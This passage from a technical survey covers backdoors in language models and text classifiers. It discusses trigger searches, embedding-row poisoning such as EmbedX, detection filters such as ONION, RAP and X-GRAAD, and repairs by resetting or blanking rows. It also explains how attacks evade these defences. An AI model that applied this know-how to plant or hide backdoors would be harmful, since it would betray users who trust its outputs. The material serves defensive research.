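The token look-up tests about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger. It inserts each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

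Three gradient-based searches, which improve a candidate step by step, never recovered the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, strings that stop a model from refusing requests whether or not it has a backdoor. Khilar reports that in an earlier competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of the triggers, no better than sampling random sentences.

The look-up had two advantages that a real defender would lack. The trigger was always in the pool, and the researchers inserted candidates at the position where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary would include a given token only about 19% of the time. Scanning all 128,256 tokens with 150 prompts each would require generating 19 million answers, and there are more than 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

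The method also fails when many tokens have the same effect as the trigger. In one backdoored Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random candidates made a safety classifier label a harmful prompt as safe. In another, the trigger ranked only 345th at getting the model to comply with harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that almost any token can jailbreak is suspicious, even if the defender never finds the trigger.

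To separate triggers from jailbreaks, they measure how a candidate changes the link between the prompt and the weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, $\theta$ the weights of its last few blocks and $x$ the prompt's vectors:

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\rVert, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

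If the trigger makes the computation bypass the refusal mechanism, small changes to the prompt should have less influence on how the weights affect refusal, so $\rho$ should fall. Nearly all the planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, while most other tokens that produced the behaviour had a higher one. The method's description gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, so the 0.80 cut-off needs testing on models that were not used to choose it.

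Some triggers also extend beyond a single token. A backdoor trained on phrases related to Joe Biden also activated on mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A scan can reveal a group of related triggers like this without showing which phrases the attacker used.

### Words that naturally favour a class

Classifiers have their own version of the jailbreak problem. If a defender searches for tokens that push film reviews towards "favourable", words of praise come out on top. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, demonstrate this on Flan-T5-small, a language model they had fine-tuned on film reviews and backdoored with the phrase "Tell me seriously." For a candidate $z$ and target class $t$, they use a few clean texts $D_{-t}$ from the other classes and compute

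$$M_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D_{-t}} \big(p(s \mid x,z) - p(t \mid x,z)\big)$$

where $s$ is the correct class of text $x$. Low values mean that $z$ moves the model's answer strongly towards $t$. "Effective" ranked first, with 0.241. "seriously" ranked 830th, with 0.798, because one word of a three-word trigger has little effect on its own.

Their remedy is a penalty, $C_t(z)$. It measures how closely the change that $z$ causes in a hidden state matches the direction from the original text to genuine texts of class $t$. Praise moves the hidden state in that direction, but a trigger reaches the same answer by another route. The combined score is

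$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$$

With $\lambda = 50$, "seriously" rose from 830th to 2nd and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th. The penalty contributes 5.0 of the 5.8 points in the score for "seriously".

The full method builds triggers token by token from the best 20 candidates. On Qwen3-4B with seven question topics, it recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens across 20 models with the three-word trigger, and found the rare token "mb" in all 20 models that used it. In a timing test on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the method took more than 23 hours per model. An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing praise as the trigger. The method detected none of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent", but other words of praise often activated the backdoor too, making it less stealthy.

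### A vocabulary scan for image generators

*TOKENSCANNER* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) scans whole vocabularies in a different field, text-to-image generation. It looks for backdoors in low-rank adapters, which are add-ons that change the text encoder (which turns the prompt into vectors), the image-producing network, or both. The scanner puts every token into four short phrases, such as "a photo of …", and measures how strongly the adapter responds. For the text encoder, the score is the distance between the token's vectors with and without the adapter. The scanner generates no images, so it measures internal responses but does not test the backdoor's behaviour.

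The scan detected 96.55% of 840 backdoored adapters and raised false alarms on 10.95% of 840 harmless ones. A trigger token ranked first in 89.40% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five in 99.40%. Each scan takes a few seconds at most.

On a public site where one adapter in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 8% of the scanner's alarms would be correct. The scanner also needs the clean base model and a set of harmless adapters for comparison, so it does not remove the need for a trusted copy. Liu and Zhang did not test adapters for language models, so their results cannot be assumed to apply to them.

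### Searching for a vector instead of a token

Testing tokens one by one is slow, so some methods search for a vector directly. They add an adjustable vector $v$ to a set of clean texts and use gradients to find the value of $v$ that pushes the model's answers most strongly towards a target class. An unrestricted search can move continuously through the whole embedding space. The embedding table contains only a limited number of points in that space, so the best vector may not match any of them.

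The search can find a vector that produces the unwanted behaviour even when no token does. For example, an invented model has two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its unwanted behaviour grows with the product of the two coordinates. Both tokens score 0, but the vector (1, 1) scores 1. The search would move towards (1, 1), which is equally far from both tokens, and replacing it with either token's vector would remove the effect.

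Some methods restrict the search to weighted blends of real rows, $v = \sum_t w_t E_{t,:}$, with weights that add up to 1. In the invented model, an equal blend is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.25. This blend still matches no token, and choosing the token with the largest weight still gives a score of 0. The search can push the weights towards a single token as it runs, but may then settle on the wrong one.

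In *CSO-LLM*'s tests on Qwen3-4B, PICCOLO, which searches among embedding vectors, recovered 3 of the phrase trigger's 60 tokens. DBS and GBDA, which search among blends of those vectors, recovered one and none. All three also failed to find the single-token trigger "mb". *CSO-LLM* uses its own continuous search only to detect a backdoor, not to identify its trigger. That search takes about 20 minutes per model and detected 35 of 40 backdoored Qwen3-4B models, compared with 38 for the paper's token-by-token search.

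Finding an effective vector does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues created their single-row attack by running this kind of search on a clean BERT classifier, so a defender searching a clean model could expect to find such a vector too. The defender therefore has to check whether one class is unusually easy to reach compared with the others, or with what they would expect from a clean model.

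A continuous search might find EmbedX's soft trigger or a vector close to it, and the defender could then look for nearby rows. None of the studies here tested this.

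## Screening token vectors in each prompt

A defender can also screen each prompt as it arrives, by scoring each token's vector after the embedding lookup and dropping any token with an abnormal score before the first transformer block. This needs no trusted copy or training data, but it does need a rule for telling abnormal vectors from ordinary ones.

### A filter based on variance

Yan and colleagues tested such a filter against their own attack, EmbedX, which moves the rows of chosen words towards a soft trigger. The filter computes how much the numbers in each vector vary. For a token $t$ whose vector has $d$ numbers with average $\bar E_t$,

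$$\text{var}_t = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(E_{t,j}-\bar E_t\right)^2$$

The filter removes tokens whose variance is far from the normal level, though Yan and colleagues give no cut-off. On five datasets, it lowered the attack success rate by 14 to 28 percentage points, to between 72% and 86%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points.

One weakness is that variance ignores direction. The vectors (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3, 0.3) point in opposite directions, and both have a variance of 0.09. If a vector's numbers average about zero, its variance is roughly its squared length divided by $d$, so the filter mostly checks length. Single-row embedding poisoning keeps the row's original length and would probably pass the filter.

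A token's variance is also the same in every prompt, so a filter with a fixed cut-off amounts to a list of banned tokens, which the defender could compute once from the stored table. That list would probably include some harmless under-trained tokens. Screening at run time improves on the list when the vectors in use differ from the stored ones, as in the attack by Yuan and colleagues, where code supplied with the model alters vectors while it runs. The filter would have to run after that code.

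### Why the trigger's vector looks ordinary

EmbedX limits how far the soft trigger may lie from the vectors of normal text. Yan and colleagues measured the soft trigger's distance from the 20th, 35th and 50th tokens of a prompt, and the limit reduced it from 0.57, 0.68 and 0.72 to 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15. At run time, the filter checks the trigger word's own embedding row instead of the soft trigger, and that row was 0.10 to 0.18 away from the same tokens.

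These distances limit what a variance filter can detect. If two vectors are a distance $D$ apart, the standard deviations of their entries (the square roots of the variances) differ by at most $D/\sqrt{d}$. Cutting the distance from 0.72 to 0.15 therefore shrinks the largest possible difference almost fivefold.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not confirm it. Yan and colleagues do not report how far ordinary tokens lie from one another, or how the filter performs against a soft trigger without the limit. They designed both the attack and the filter, and had little reason to look for a stronger filter. A filter that took direction into account might do better, so the 72% to 86% result applies to one simple statistic, not to vector screening in general.

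### Looking for surprising words

Yan and colleagues' other filter examines the words themselves. It simplifies ONION, a defence that Qi, Chen and colleagues proposed in *ONION* (2020). ONION uses the language model GPT-2 to compute a text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, and then repeats the calculation with each word left out in turn. *MSDT* (2022) writes the suspicion score of word $i$ as

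$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ the perplexity without that word. Suppose "The film was cf dull" has a perplexity of 900. Leaving out "cf" lowers it to 150 and leaving out "dull" lowers it to 880, so "cf" scores 750 and "dull" scores 20 (all invented numbers). ONION deletes words that score above a threshold, which the defender sets using clean texts. The simplified version needs no clean texts because it deletes every word whose removal lowers the perplexity at all. In the example, it would delete "dull" as well.

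| Dataset | Variance filter: attack success left | Variance filter: accuracy lost | Word filter: triggers detected | Word filter: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 76% | 3.0 points | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 74% | 1.6 points | 50.3% | 20.6% |
| Twitter (hateful posts) | 86% | 1.2 points | 69.3% | 11.2% |
| Emotion (six emotions) | 72% | 0.4 points | 73.7% | 19.4% |
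| Alpaca (instructions) | 82% | 0.5 points | 18.2% | 11.5% |

The word filter did worst on Alpaca, where the triggers were everyday words such as "report" and "secret", which a language model does not score as very unusual. It worked better on misspellings, lowering the attack success rate by about 60% when the trigger was "appple". Its deletions also damaged clean texts, and clean accuracy dropped by around 25% in the test with the trigger "quixotic". The variance filter stopped fewer attacks but did far less damage.

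### Ten triggers in 10,000 prompts

The best detection rate in the table, 73.7%, comes with a false-alarm rate of 19.4%. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 prompts carry a trigger. The filter catches about seven of them and wrongly flags 1,938 of the other 9,990. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.737}{10 \times 0.737 + 9{,}990 \times 0.194} = \frac{7.4}{7.4 + 1{,}938} \approx 0.4\%$$

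or about one in 264. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.08%.

The 19.4% is also a lenient count, because Yan and colleagues recorded a false alarm only when the filter deleted more than three words from a text without a trigger. It excludes clean texts that lost one to three words.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. It is impractical for people to review 1,938 harmless prompts to find seven bad ones. Having the software delete the suspicious words automatically avoids this review, but many users then get an answer to a prompt with words missing.

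### STRIP and RAP

Two other defences from the same period test whether the model's answer is unusually hard to change. A backdoor trigger is supposed to override everything else in the text, so further changes to a triggered text should have little effect on the answer.

*STRIP* (2019) introduced the idea for images. The defender overlays an incoming picture with many others, one at a time, and records the model's predictions. If the predictions hardly vary, the picture probably contains a trigger. In the text version, the defender makes $N$ copies of the input and replaces a share of the words in each. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) reports that STRIP missed 1.1% of triggered texts on average when it was set to reject 3% of clean ones.

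Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, use a single, carefully prepared change. Yang also led the work on single-row poisoning, and RAP turns the same technique to defence. The defender picks a rare word $\hat t$ and adjusts only its row, until adding the word to a clean text lowers the probability of the protected class $y_T$ by a moderate amount, such as 0.1. For each incoming text $x$ that the model puts in that class, the defender then computes

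$$\delta = p(y_T \mid x) - p(y_T \mid x + \hat t)$$

A small $\delta$ is suspicious. The probability might drop from 0.95 to 0.80 for a genuine favourable review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a review with a trigger. The defender sets the cut-off for $\delta$ using clean validation texts. The added word must not be too strong, or it would also lower the probability for triggered texts.

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption behind this by putting a trigger into strings of random words. Single-row poisoning still worked 99.98% of the time. They acknowledge that an attacker could train the model so that its predictions on clean texts are equally hard to change, which would narrow the gap that RAP relies on.

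RAP needs only two predictions per text, compared with $N+1$ for STRIP. ONION needs one prediction plus perplexity calculations for the whole text and for each version with one word removed, so a 200-word review takes 201 perplexity calculations. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text for ONION.

### Conflicting results on single-row poisoning

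In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared the three defences on a BERT classifier with a single poisoned row. STRIP and RAP left the attack success rate at 100%, while ONION cut it to 20.32%. In 2021, Yang and colleagues found that RAP worked best of the three against the same attack, with each defence set to reject 1% of clean texts. The table gives the share of triggered texts that got past each defence.

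| Test | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, IMDb (film reviews) | 1.12% | 6.58% | 0.52% |
| 2021, Yelp (business reviews) | 48.01% | 3.62% | 0.02% |
| 2021, Amazon (product reviews) | 23.04% | 5.36% | 0.07% |
| 2021, Twitter (offensive posts) | 87.89% | 55.90% | 0.18% |
| 2021, Jigsaw (offensive comments) | 68.82% | 27.23% | 9.67% |
| 2022, SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 100% | 20.32% | 100% |

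STRIP does poorly because its designers assumed that an attacker would insert several triggers, so that at least one would survive the replacements. If the text has a single trigger word and STRIP replaces 40% of the words in each copy, each copy has a 40% chance of losing the trigger. The predictions then vary across copies as they would for a clean text.

RAP's result is harder to explain, especially as Xu Sun is an author of both papers. Zhang and colleagues say that the detectors fail on attacks without trigger words, but single-row poisoning uses one. The way they used the methods may have affected the result, since they describe all three as finding and deleting suspicious words, whereas STRIP and RAP judge the text as a whole and do not identify individual words. The short sentences of SST-2, which was not among the 2021 datasets, may also have contributed. Until somebody repeats the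 test, the 100% figure is weak evidence that RAP cannot detect single-row poisoning.

ONION has an advantage here because it doesn't use the suspect model. It works the same way whether the attacker changed one embedding row or every weight, as long as the trigger is a strange word in an otherwise normal sentence. Even so, in Zhang and colleagues' tests of embedding surgery and ordinary data poisoning with rare words, the attack success rate was still about 54% with ONION. Because ONION examines only the text, the difference from 20.32% may come from the trigger words or the threshold.

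ONION handles offensive posts poorly because insults, like triggers, are often rare words. It deletes both, and the classifier then labels the remaining text inoffensive. ONION also fails almost completely against triggers that are natural sentences, 93.58% to 100% of which got past it in the 2021 tests. Newer attacks exploit this weakness. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that two attacks on language models, Sleeper and Paraesthesia, still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles after ONION had cleaned the text.

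### Scoring tokens by attention and gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, look at what each token does inside the model. Their method, X-GRAAD, starts from two observations about triggers: other tokens pay them a lot of attention, and the answer is very sensitive to their vectors. For token $k$, let $A_k$ be the attention it receives from all tokens, averaged over every layer and attention head, and let $G_k$ be the length of the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the token's vector. The token's score is

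$$\text{score}_k = (A_k - \bar A)\cdot\frac{G_k}{\bar G}$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ are averages over the text. $\bar A$ is always 1, because every token has one unit of attention to distribute. A trigger that receives 3 units and has four times the average gradient scores (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. An ordinary word with 1.1 units and 0.8 times the average gradient scores 0.08.

If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the suspicious token and runs the model again. For a trigger such as "cf", the tokenizer then produces different token numbers, so the model no longer fetches the altered row. The usual threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts, so about 5% of clean texts are also misspelled. For ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, the threshold is the 65th percentile, so about 35% of them are misspelled.

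A variance filter needs only the embedding rows that the model has just looked up, so it can run before the transformer blocks. X-GRAAD has to run later because it uses attention weights, which those blocks compute, and a gradient, which is computed backwards from the model's output. The suspicious vector therefore passes through the whole model once before the defender can score it, and the defender has to hold back the first output. On SST-2, X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds, compared with about 28 for RAP and 120 to 124 for ONION.

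Das and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0% on BERT for every combination of three attacks and three datasets. That rate looks too low, because the defended classifier still got 7% to 9% of clean SST-2 texts wrong, and ordinary mistakes normally count towards the success rate. Das and colleagues may have counted successes differently. The method also worked against three trigger phrases, including "james bond", because the model had come to rely mainly on one word in each.

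The results were less consistent on DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. In one test on news articles, the attack success rate was 48.5% with X-GRAAD and 3.9% with ONION. None of the tests covered single-row poisoning or EmbedX. EmbedX may be the harder of the two to catch this way, because its training penalises unusual gradients in triggered texts. On Yan and colleagues' measure of the difference between first-layer gradients for triggered and clean texts, EmbedX scored 0.23 and single-row poisoning 2.16.

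## Resetting, blanking and deleting: what each removes

A defender who suspects a token can reset its embedding row to the trusted copy's values, blank the row with values such as the padding token's, or delete the token from each prompt. How much of the backdoor each of these quick remedies removes depends on whether the attacker stored it in the row, the deeper weights or both.

### Nine outcomes in three invented models

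Suppose a film-review classifier gives each token a vector of two numbers. It adds up the first numbers of all the tokens and labels the review favourable if the total is above zero. "dull" has the vector (−1, 0) and the padding token has (0, 0). The meaningless string "cf" has (0, 0.9) in the trusted copy. An attacker could turn "cf" into a trigger in three ways:

- Row only: the attacker changes the row of "cf" to (5, 0) and nothing else, as in single-row poisoning.
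- Deeper weights only: the row of "cf" stays at (0, 0.9), but the attacker trains the deeper layers to add 5 to the total whenever a token's second number is above 0.5.
- Both: the deeper layers add 5 whenever a token's second number is below −0.5, and the attacker changes the row of "cf" to (0, −0.8). EmbedX works like this.

All three models give "dull" a total of −1 and "dull cf" a total of 4. The table shows the total for "dull cf" after each remedy, and what remains of the backdoor.

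| Where the backdoor is | Reset the row | Blank the row | Delete "cf" from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row only | −1; nothing remains | −1; nothing remains, but "cf" loses its own vector | −1; the altered row remains |
| Deeper weights only | 4; the backdoor still works | −1; the deeper response remains | −1; the deeper response remains |
| Both | −1; the deeper response remains | −1; the deeper response remains | −1; the altered row and the deeper response remain |

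A reset removes only what the attacker stored in the row. If the backdoor is in the deeper weights, the trusted copy contains the vector that those weights respond to, so the reset changes nothing. Blanking the row stops "cf" from triggering the backdoor because the second number in its vector is no longer above 0.5. The deeper layers would still add 5 for any other token whose second number is above 0.5, such as one with the vector (0, 0.7).

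Eight of the nine totals are −1, but the backdoor is completely gone in only two cases. An attack success rate measured with the known trigger therefore cannot show whether a repair removed the backdoor or only blocked one way of activating it.

### What happens when researchers swap the tables

Two studies tested where a backdoor is stored by exchanging embedding tables between a clean and a backdoored BERT. Ji, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, attacked the general-purpose model before fine-tuning. They trained it to give the classification token a fixed final vector whenever the text contained a trigger. A classifier later built on the model receives the same vector for every triggered text, so it assigns them all the same class.

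They then built two hybrids, one with the clean embedding table and the backdoored transformer blocks, and one with the backdoored embedding table and the clean blocks. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through the hybrids and both original models, and compared the output vectors. In the results table, 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

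| Hybrid | Compared with the backdoored model: clean texts, triggered texts | Compared with the clean model: clean texts, triggered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean table, backdoored blocks | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.00 |
| Backdoored table, clean blocks | 0.97, −0.02 | 0.97, 0.97 |

Replacing the backdoored model's embedding table with a clean one, which resets every row at once, had no measurable effect on the backdoor. Putting the backdoored table into the clean model introduced no harmful behaviour. The backdoor ended up in the transformer blocks even though Ji and colleagues had let training change the table as well.

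Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) ran the same test in *Apple of Sodom* on a BERT model that produces sentence vectors, which other software uses to compare meanings. Their attack changes the vector of any sentence that contains a trigger such as "cf". They put 200 sentences, with and without a trigger, through the four combinations and plotted the results in two dimensions. The clean sentences largely overlapped, while the triggered ones formed two groups according to which model's transformer blocks had processed them. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing the embedding layer does not stop their attack. Their evidence supports the 2021 result but is less precise, because it is a plot without similarity scores.

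Both attacks used training rather than editing an embedding row directly. Single-row poisoning would give the opposite result, because only the embedding table differs from the original model. With EmbedX, neither hybrid should respond fully to the trigger words, because the clean table lacks the link to the soft trigger and the clean blocks lack the trained response to it. These predictions follow from how the attacks work, but neither study tested them.

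### Why blanking succeeded where resetting failed

The swap tests seem to conflict with the work on Backdoor Token Unlearning (BTU), which blanks suspicious rows of the embedding table. Ji and colleagues concluded from the swap tests that the table plays no vital part in a backdoor, whereas Jiang and colleagues concluded from the BTU work that a backdoor depends heavily on the trigger tokens' rows. Jiang and colleagues also compared different repairs to the flagged rows of a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 with 10% of the data poisoned, and the results resolve most of the conflict.

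| Repair | Sentence trigger: attack success, clean accuracy | Structure trigger: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 91.03% | 86.89%, 90.48% |
| Reset to the base model's rows | 99.88%, 90.87% | 43.56%, 90.59% |
| Add random noise | 13.82%, 88.86% | 26.00%, 90.01% |
| Blank whole rows | 4.91%, 90.24% | 29.71%, 89.70% |
| Blank only the most-changed coordinates | 5.50%, 90.67% | 24.91%, 90.47% |

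Resetting failed against the sentence trigger, as it had in the swap tests, presumably because the deeper layers still responded to the restored rows. Blanking replaced the trigger's rows with vectors those layers had not learned to respond to. Random noise also stopped most attacks, which suggests that removing the vector the layers respond to matters more than what replaces it.

Ji and colleagues asked where the attacker's changes were stored, while Jiang and colleagues tested what the backdoor needed to activate. A backdoor can be stored entirely in the deeper weights and still need the trigger's ordinary vector to activate. Jiang and colleagues' reset result for the sentence trigger contradicts their further claim that the trigger tokens' rows hold most of the backdoor information.

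Resetting halved the success rate of the structure trigger, but Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. Training moves the embedding rows of common words such as "when" and "if" further than those of rare words, so more of this backdoor may have been in the embedding table.

### The early feed-forward layers

Besides attention, each transformer block has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, found that the early feed-forward parts matter most to a backdoor and work together with the embedding table.

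The first experiments used tiny three-block models trained on lists of positive and negative words, in which a positive trigger word switched the output to negative words. Each component was tested by replacing its output with its average output on texts without the trigger. Doing this to any one feed-forward layer removed the negative output completely. The backdoors were strongest when training could change only the embedding table and the first feed-forward layer.

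They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters and 24 blocks, to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. A separate classifier rated the output, and the attack success rate was the average probability of toxicity it assigned. The rate was 29% with the trigger and 3% without. Averaging out the feed-forward part of block 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the 29% to between 13% and 19%, and averaging out blocks 2 and 3 together lowered it to 12%. From block 9 onwards, averaging out any part made little difference. Averaging out the first block's feed-forward part brought the rate to zero, but the model stopped writing coherent language.

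Lamparth and Reuel also tried to build a backdoor in a clean GPT-2 Medium by replacing two early feed-forward layers with simple matrices. The success rate rose from 0% to 3%. It reached 6% when they also overwrote 40% of the numbers in the trigger tokens' embedding rows with numbers from a swear word's row. Both effects are small, but they fit a mechanism in which the row supplies a signal and the early layers act on it. In such a mechanism, blanking the row would remove the signal before it reached those layers.

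The backdoors in the larger model were weak, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their findings need to be tested on stronger attacks and newer models. They also exclude attacks that edit weights directly, so the results do not cover single-row poisoning.

### Other inputs that reach the same behaviour

After blanking, another suitable input can still activate the backdoor behaviour in the deeper layers. EmbedX's design makes such inputs more likely. Yan and colleagues chose the soft trigger so that small changes to it would barely affect the model's output. The deeper layers therefore respond to a region around the soft trigger, and any token with a row in that region may work. Li and colleagues add that the attack places the soft trigger in a dense part of the embedding space, where many ordinary rows lie. The attack's false-trigger rate is 1%, so few of those rows can be setting off the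 backdoor by accident.

Backdoors can also generalise beyond the words used in training, as the Joe Biden backdoor tested by Hughes and colleagues did. Blanking "Biden" would have left the names of other presidents as working triggers. *AdvBDGen* (2024) describes an attack that deliberately varies the trigger to suit each prompt, and some variants still work after a defender has trained the model to ignore others. Blanking a few rows instead would face the same difficulty.

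If a trigger consists of several tokens, blanking one of them may be enough to disable it. Ji and colleagues used the trigger "uw", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "u" and "w". Inserting "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however often they repeated it. Blanking the "w" fragment should therefore disable the trigger, but it would also damage all other words that contain it.

### Common words, sentence structure and style

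Some triggers are words the model needs all the time. Ji and colleagues planted nine everyday words as triggers in one model and then fine-tuned it on 8,000 Amazon reviews. "The" occurred 40,124 times in those reviews, about five times per review. The backdoor survived, and adding an average of 1.72 copies of "the" was enough to change the classifier's answer. The copies already in a normal review did not activate the backdoor because it required more than a certain number of them.

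Blanking "the" would alter about five tokens in an average review to neutralise one or two. Deleting can be more selective, since the defender could remove only the surplus copies, but nobody in these studies tried that. Words of praise and blame were poorer triggers. After fine-tuning, "bad" needed 14.8 insertions and "great" 8.4, compared with 2.13 for "can". Ji and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which changes the words that matter for the task. The triggers most likely to survive fine-tuning may therefore be grammatical words, which a text generator needs most.

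In BTU's results against the structure trigger, flagging a larger share of the vocabulary in each round lowers the attack success rate, but it also removes part of the vectors for a larger number of ordinary words.

| Tokens flagged per round | Structure trigger: attack success, clean accuracy | Sentence trigger: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 91.52%, 90.75% | 100%, 91.03% |
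| About 916 (3%) | 37.91%, 90.56% | 5.91%, 91.05% |
| About 1,526 (5%) | 24.77%, 90.17% | 4.84%, 90.96% |
| About 3,052 (10%) | 15.96%, 89.73% | 4.87%, 87.56% |

Flagging more than 3% of the vocabulary barely weakens the fixed-sentence trigger any further, whereas the structure trigger keeps weakening up to 10%. The drop in accuracy looks modest, but a sentiment classifier can often do without "when" and "if". A model that follows instructions needs these words, because "delete the file when the backup is complete" means something different without "when".

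Other triggers offer even less to blank:

- Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) use the arrangement of several languages within a paragraph. The defender would have to damage the vocabulary of a whole language.
- *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses an emotional writing style, which many different words can express.
- ProAttack, which *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) describes, uses the prompt itself as the trigger. Blanking its words would remove the user's instructions.
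- Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, in *MetaBackdoor*, use the positions of tokens and leave the text unchanged. A blanked token still occupies its place. Deleting tokens would shift the positions of those that follow, but only by accident would this disable the trigger.

### Measured costs

The measured loss in performance from editing rows is small, but almost all the measurements come from classifiers. In the comparison of repairs, resetting changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Blanking whole rows lowered it by about 0.8 points, and blanking only the most-changed coordinates lowered it by at most 0.4. Adding noise lowered it by 2.2 points with the sentence trigger. Jiang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. On two further datasets, IMDb and a second collection of offensive posts, BTU lowered accuracy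 by at most 0.44 points.

These figures do not include the effect of blanking special tokens, such as the classification token, which would probably ruin the classifier. Jiang and colleagues exempt those tokens. They also train the repaired model on clean data for three passes, at a fortieth of the learning rate they use for detection. They do not report accuracy before this training, so the immediate damage from blanking may be larger than the figures show. Getting the same results also requires clean labelled examples.

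Deletion reduced accuracy more in the same paper, because the detector removed many harmless words. Jiang and colleagues cleaned the training texts with ONION, which looks for surprising words, and accuracy fell by 0.9 to 9.4 points across twelve tests. Deleting only the trigger would lower it far less, but the defender would first have to know which token it is.

### Expected costs that nobody has measured

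Blanking a word removes its meaning. If the word is rare, a standard test set will hardly show the loss, but people who use the word every day would notice it at once.

Blanking can also make different words identical to the model. Suppose a hospital's model has separate rows for "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) and "bradycardia" (a slow one), and the defender blanks both completely. Two notes that differ only in this word then produce exactly the same output. Partial blanking would keep some of the difference. Resetting removes less, since it restores the word's general meaning and loses only what fine-tuning added, but a specialist may need that addition. If the developers added the word to the vocabulary themselves, the official base model has no row to restore.

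In a model with a shared table, complete blanking also changes the output score of token $j$, which becomes

$$\text{score}_j = h \cdot E_{p,:}$$

where $h$ is the final internal vector and $p$ is the padding token, leaving aside any constant that the model adds. The blanked word now gets the same score as padding. If training has taught the model never to write padding, it will hardly ever write the blanked word either. If the padding row is all zeros, the score is always 0. In a model whose other scores happen to be negative, the blanked word would then have the highest score at every step.

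The defender can avoid this by keeping the original table for the output and editing a separate copy for the input. GPT-2 uses one table for both, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only as a classifier, so the effect of blanking on the text it generates is unknown.

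## Removing backdoors from the other weights

Removing a backdoor from the deeper weights is harder than repairing embedding rows, because no deeper weight belongs to a particular token. Five kinds of method exist, with different requirements.

| Method | What the defender needs | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Clean labelled examples | Clean examples also retrain the parts that hold the backdoor |
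| Pruning | Clean examples, or prompts that a safe model would refuse | The backdoor is in weights that ordinary text hardly uses, or that react unusually strongly to a trigger |
| Mixing | Clean examples and a trusted copy | Some blend of the two models is accurate and has no backdoor |
| Adversarial removal | Examples of wanted and unwanted answers | The defender can guess roughly what the attacker wants |
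| Detection-guided unlearning | Clean examples and some triggered texts | Triggered texts have abnormal hidden states |

### Why further training misses a rare trigger

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples. At each step, the software computes a gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. For the embedding row of token $t$, the gradient is a sum over the positions where that token occurs:

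$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_{t,:}} = \sum_{i\,:\,t_i = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^{0}}$$

$L$ is the error on a batch of texts, and $h_i^0$ is the vector that enters the first transformer block at position $i$. The gradient for a token's embedding row is a sum with one term for each time the token occurs in the batch. If the token does not occur, the gradient is exactly zero and the row does not change, whatever the learning rate.

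A rare trigger such as "cf" is unlikely to occur in the defender's clean texts. Sixty-four film-review sentences of about ten words each can update at most around 640 of BERT's 30,522 embedding rows, or 2%, and most of those belong to common words.

One of the rule's two exceptions is weight decay, which in its usual form multiplies every row by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. With $\eta = 0.00002$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, 10,000 steps would shorten the row by only 0.2% and leave its direction unchanged.

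The other exception is a text generator that uses one table for input and output. There, the output scores add a second term to the gradient:

$$\sum_n (p_{n,t} - y_{n,t})\,h_n$$

Here $h_n$ is the final internal vector at prediction $n$, $p_{n,t}$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $y_{n,t}$ is 1 if $t$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, every $y_{n,t}$ is 0, so training pushes the row away from $h_n$, usually very slightly because $p_{n,t}$ is tiny. This makes the model less likely to output the token, but does nothing in particular to restore the row's original meaning as an input.

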